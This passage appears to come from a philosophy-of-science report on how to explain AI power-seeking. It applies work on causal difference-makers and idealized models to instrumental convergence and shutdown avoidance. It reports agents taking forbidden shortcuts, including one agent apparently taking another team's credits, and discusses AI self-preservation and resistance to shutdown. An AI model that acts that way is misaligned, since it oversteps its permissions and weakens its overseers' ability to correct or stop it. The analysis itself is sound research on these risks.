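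We might still want to know how much of the 17% is due to each factor. If we start with a system that has training A and no goals, adding goal pursuit raises the rate by 1 point, and then switching to training B raises it by another 16. If we switch the training first, the rate doesn't change, and adding goal pursuit then raises it by all 17 points. The amount we attribute to goal pursuit is therefore 1 point or 17, depending only on the order in which we make the changes.

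Phenylketonuria, an inherited disease discussed in *Causal selection in context* (2025), has a similar structure. People with certain mutations can't break down phenylalanine, an amino acid in food, and eating it can cause them severe cognitive impairment and organ damage. The harm requires both the mutation and phenylalanine in the diet. People usually call the disease genetic, even though doctors treat it by restricting diet.

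### Causes that vary and causes that don't

Biologists often explain a trait by citing a gene, although the gene can do nothing without the rest of the cell. John Stuart Mill thought there was no scientific basis for singling out one cause and calling the others mere conditions. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tried to supply such a basis by distinguishing potential difference-makers, which would change the outcome if they changed, from actual difference-makers, which vary in the population under study and account for differences in the outcome.

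For example, cells use an enzyme called RNA polymerase to copy DNA into RNA. Changing the enzyme would change the RNA, but typical cells all have the same enzyme. Their DNA sequences vary, so they explain why one RNA molecule differs from another.

In the imaginary laboratory, training accounts for the whole gap between 1% and 17% among systems that all pursue goals, and goal pursuit is only a potential difference-maker there. Among systems that all had training B, goal pursuit accounts for the whole gap between 0% and 17%.

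Most populations are more mixed. If the four kinds of system are equally common, the average rate is 4.5%, and the variance of the rates (their average squared distance from 4.5) is 52.25. Systems that pursue goals average 9% and the others average 0%, which accounts for 20.25 of the variance. The two kinds of training average 0.5% and 8.5%, which accounts for another 16. The remaining 16 comes from the combination of the two factors. The table shows how these shares change with the population. The two kinds of training are equally common except in the last row.

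| Population | Due to goal pursuit | Due to training | Due to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half pursue goals | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% pursue goals | 11% | 80% | 9% |
| All pursue goals | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half pursue goals, all had training B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Goal pursuit has the same effect on a system with a given kind of training in every row, and only the mix of systems differs. As more AI products become agents, we should therefore expect training to explain more of the variation that studies find, even if goal pursuit matters as much as before.

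### Two comparisons

When several causes work only together, opposing sides in the debate about power-seeking can both be right. Goal pursuit explains why Russell's robot protects its off switch when a machine that follows a painted line to the café doesn't. To explain why one capable agent would seize power and another wouldn't, Thorstad is right to look at their other values, many of which AI systems get from training.

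Potochnik's *Eight Other Questions about Explanation* describes an approach that builds such comparisons into the thing to be explained. Asking why a car crashed at night rather than not crashing at all is different from asking why it crashed at night rather than during the day. Similarly, if we compare GLM-5.1 with a program that had no task, having a task to finish explains why GLM-5.1 took another team's credits. GPT-5.5 had the same task and left the credits alone, so the task can't explain why the two agents acted differently.

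Some of the disagreement remains because people also disagree about what rates belong in the table. Omohundro's phrase "of any design" implies that the rate in the bottom row is high however a system is trained. Amodei expects the rate to depend on which motives a model inherited from human writing and which of them later training selected. Byrnes expects it to be high for any superintelligence that gets its abilities from search, unless someone finds a way to prevent this. Choosing a different comparison won't settle who is right about systems that nobody has built.

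The zeros in the top row are also doubtful. A text predictor with access to tools might seek power because it is imitating a schemer. If this happened in 5% of the systems that had training B and no goals, goal pursuit would add 12 percentage points instead of 17.

### Who chooses the population?

Waters hoped to show that the difference between genes and the rest of the cell doesn't merely reflect what biologists find interesting. Northcott (2009) argues in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* that he didn't succeed. Northcott discusses experiments on fruit flies in which eye colour varied because one gene varied. Depriving some flies of a necessary protein could also have changed their eye colour, but none of the flies in the experiment lacked it. Northcott accepts that once we have chosen a population, the facts determine which factors are actual difference-makers. But our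 choice of population depends on our interests, and it already excludes some causes.

Likewise, if researchers study only agents that pursue tasks, goal pursuit can't show up as a cause, however much influence it has. This is harmless for a company that has decided to use an agent and is choosing which one to buy. A company that hasn't decided whether to use an agent at all needs to compare agents with systems that have no goals. In the imaginary laboratory, moving from training B to training A would remove 16 of the 17 points, and using a system without goals would remove all of them.

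According to *Causal selection in context*, what scientists try to explain also depends on which causes their methods let them study. That seems true of research on power-seeking. Experimenters can easily swap one model for another, and mathematicians can easily permute a reward function, so it isn't surprising that the experiments are mostly about models and prompts and the theorems are mostly about goals and options.

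Waters had another criterion for cases in which several causes vary at once, which he called fine-grained specificity. DNA has it because it can have a huge number of sequences, and different sequences generally produce different RNA. An agent's goal is specific for much of what the agent does, since a robot told to fetch tea rather than coffee will bring tea. But if the instrumental convergence thesis is true, the goal isn't specific for power-seeking, because the robot would protect its off switch in either case. This is no reason to leave goals out of the explanation. Biologists cite the mutation that causes Huntington's disease even though both the mutation and the disease are either present or absent.

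According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, Waters later emphasized that explanations based on actual difference-makers cover little. Differences between genes explain why proteins differ, but they leave a "vast explanatory void" about everything else a cell needs to make proteins. Likewise, a study that attributed the gap between 1% and 17% to training would not explain why either group seeks power at all.

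### Distorting the difference-maker

So far, this report has treated the model as accurate about goal pursuit and as leaving other things out. Rice argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided into accurate parts that represent the difference-makers and false parts that distort only what is irrelevant. Scientists often need the false assumptions to use the mathematics at all, and these assumptions distort the difference-makers too.

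One of the cases in his *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* is the eider, a sea duck that dives for mussels in the Arctic winter. Eiders gain the most energy from diving in the middle of their foraging cycle, when the current is slack, but they often dive most at the beginning and end, when it is strong. Biologists divided a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps, in each of which a model duck could dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice. The biologists then calculated which sequence would gain the most energy over the cycle, allowing for the time a duck needs to grind up and digest mussels. The result matched the behaviour of real ducks better than models that considered only the time available or only the energy gained from each dive.

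The proposed explanation is that natural selection favoured this behaviour. But optimality models like this one typically assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents and selection pressures that never change. No real population evolves this way, so the model distorts natural selection itself. Rice still thinks the model explains the ducks' behaviour, because it correctly shows how the best strategy depends on tides and digestion.

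Even the Ising model, Weisberg's example of minimalist idealization, has this problem. A perfectly sharp transition requires infinitely many particles, but a lump of iron has finitely many. Rice concludes that physicists distort the process that produces the transition. However, John Norton, whose view Potochnik mentions, regards setting a quantity to infinity as an approximation, and a lump of iron does contain an enormous number of atoms.

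### Perfect rationality and random goals

The early theorems about power-seeking look a lot like the duck model. They are meant to isolate goal-directed optimization, yet they assume that agents optimize perfectly. Robustness analysis can test whether this assumption matters by replacing it and checking whether the result still holds. Rice quotes philosophers who apply this method to economic models and say that self-interest isn't important to a model's explanation if another assumption about behaviour gives the same results.

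In the four-room building, agents that settle for a good enough room avoid shutdown as often as perfect optimizers do, so by this test perfect rationality isn't important to the explanation. But an agent that draws a room at random avoids shutdown just as often, so by the same test goal pursuit isn't important either.

The hallway with ten junctions is a better test, because an agent that opens doors at random almost never gets through it. Perfect planners with exchangeable goals avoid shutdown there 75% of the time. If they mistakenly open the shutdown door 1% of the time at each junction, the figure falls only to about 68%. Relaxing the assumption of perfect planning therefore changes the result little, while removing goal pursuit nearly eliminates it. This is the result a defender of the minimalist reading needs, but it comes from one invented example and depends on the error rate.

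The assumption of random goals is harder to defend, because the 75% figure depends on it. If most of the optimizers rank shutdown first, most of them will shut down.

Rice's example of the Hardy–Weinberg model has the same feature. The model predicts how common each pair of gene variants will be in the next generation. If 60% of the copies of a gene are of one type and 40% are of another, 36% of the offspring will have two copies of the first type, 48% will have one of each, and 16% will have two of the second. This prediction assumes completely random mating in an infinite population with no selection, mutation or migration. Geneticists still use the model as a baseline. If only 30% of the offspring have one copy of each type, the population departs from the assumptions in some way.

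Random goals could serve as a baseline in the same way. If trained agents avoided shutdown much less often than agents with random goals, that would be evidence that training had made a difference. But the baseline would not describe the trained agents themselves.

Rice defends distorted models by arguing that systems with very different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour, a phenomenon called universality. For magnets and fluids, physicists have mathematical techniques that show why most of the details don't affect that behaviour. Omohundro's claim that systems of every design converge on one architecture would, if true, similarly justify leaving most design details out of a model of AI, but he gave only an informal argument for it, not a mathematical demonstration like the physicists'.

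### Hawks and doves

A model that doesn't describe any real system might still answer a question about what is possible. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, give the example of the Hawk–Dove game. Animals of the same species often hold back when they fight, which is puzzling if the winner of an all-out fight gains food or mates. Biologists commonly explained this restraint by its benefit to the species. John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to know whether selection among individuals could produce it on its own.

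In the game, two animals compete for something worth V. Hawks fight until they win or get injured, and injury lowers an animal's payoff by C. Doves retreat from Hawks and share with other Doves. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning or being injured, so each gets an average payoff of (V − C)/2. If C is greater than V, the population settles where a fraction V/C of the animals are Hawks. With V at 2 and C at 10, that is one in five. A Hawk's expected payoff is then 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, and a Dove's is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so neither type has an advantage.

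The game also assumes an infinite population, asexual reproduction and the same payoffs in every contest. Rohwer and Rice conclude that it doesn't accurately represent the causes of restraint in any real species, so it isn't an explanation of restraint. They still call it explanatory, because it shows that selection among individuals is compatible with restraint. They think Weisberg's classification doesn't cover such models and propose adding "hypothetical pattern idealization" to it.

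The coffee robot could belong in this category, as a how-possibly explanation of resistance to shutdown. Such an explanation is worthwhile, but most people who cite the example want more from it.

### What Strevens could reply

Rohwer and Rice consider a reply, in the spirit of Strevens's account, that the game might be wrong about every particular fight and still describe the right type of cause, namely natural selection. They answer that no real population undergoes even the type of selection the game describes.

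This reply works better for AI. "Selecting actions because of their expected contribution to a goal" describes something that some real systems appear to do, at least roughly. Most of the agents that took shortcuts tried the approved route first and linked the shortcut to the task in their messages. An agent doesn't have to be flawless to notice that it can't finish a task after shutdown. On Strevens's reading, "perfectly rational" can stand for any level of rationality from "good enough to notice this" upwards, as "free" stands for a range of small costs in the petrol station example.

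Whether the flag is accurate depends on what is being explained. When the approved route couldn't succeed, a flawless optimizer that cared only about its task would have taken the shortcut in all 210 runs, but the agents took it in 37. The idealized optimizer may help explain why any agents took the shortcut, but it poorly predicts how often they did. The error probably comes less from assuming flawless reasoning than from assuming a single goal, since an agent that also cares about the rules can reason perfectly and still not take the shortcut.

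### Leaving out causes on purpose

Potochnik would allow a model to leave out more than Strevens would. She thinks scientists sometimes use false assumptions to signal that a factor made no difference, but more often to signal that they are interested in something else. On her view, a model can idealize away even an important difference-maker to draw attention to another one. To show the causal pattern that connects having a goal to protecting the means of achieving it, a model could therefore treat all training as alike, even though training changes the rate seventeenfold in the imaginary laboratory.

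She accepts that a good explanation of this kind may be a bad basis for prediction. Such explanations are also limited in what they can explain. Rice quotes a paper in which Potochnik requires an explanation of an event to take account of every cause that significantly influenced the event's probability. By that requirement, an explanation of why a particular system with training B sought power would have to mention its training.

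Potochnik's view seems the best defence of the coffee robot example, provided people claim only that the example shows a pattern. The view doesn't help defend Omohundro's stronger claim that a system's design is irrelevant. That claim does more than direct attention away from design, and it is false if design turns out to matter.

### Do instrumental goals come from how AI systems are made?

Fourie denies that instrumental goals are malfunctions. In the original version of *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2025) described AI systems' tendencies, such as self-preservation, as "per se outcomes of their constitution". This could be true of every power-seeking system in the imaginary laboratory, but only because a system's constitution includes both its training and whatever makes it pursue goals. The description doesn't identify which features of the constitution matter.

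The revised version is more useful. Fourie now relies on what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, or what must be true for some end to be achieved. A bed has to be stable and roughly flat to support a sleeper, although nothing in the nature of wood requires it to do so. Similarly, an AI system may need resources or continued operation because of the end people gave it, how long it pursues that end, and its environment. None of these is enough alone. For example, a long task may not require gathering resources if they are already plentiful.

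Other instrumental behaviour arises when separate causes meet by accident. Aristotle's example was a man who goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. An unusual request from a user might similarly combine with something a model learned in training. Fourie thinks developers can't predict or eliminate all such accidents.

Fourie's argument is weakest where it moves from what an end requires to what a system does. A house needs bricks, but that doesn't mean anyone will lay them. In the blocked office tasks, the agents needed the shortcut to finish, and most left the task unfinished. Fourie could answer that training gave those agents other ends, such as following rules, and that what is necessary depends on all of a system's ends together. This is plausible, and he does say that developers, companies and users may impose different ends on the same system,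 but it makes training part of the explanation again.

Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals because we can't remove them like software bugs. He suggests, among other things, giving systems shorter planning horizons, so that gathering resources and staying switched on become less necessary. Some of those goals might disappear altogether in a system that plans only ten minutes ahead.
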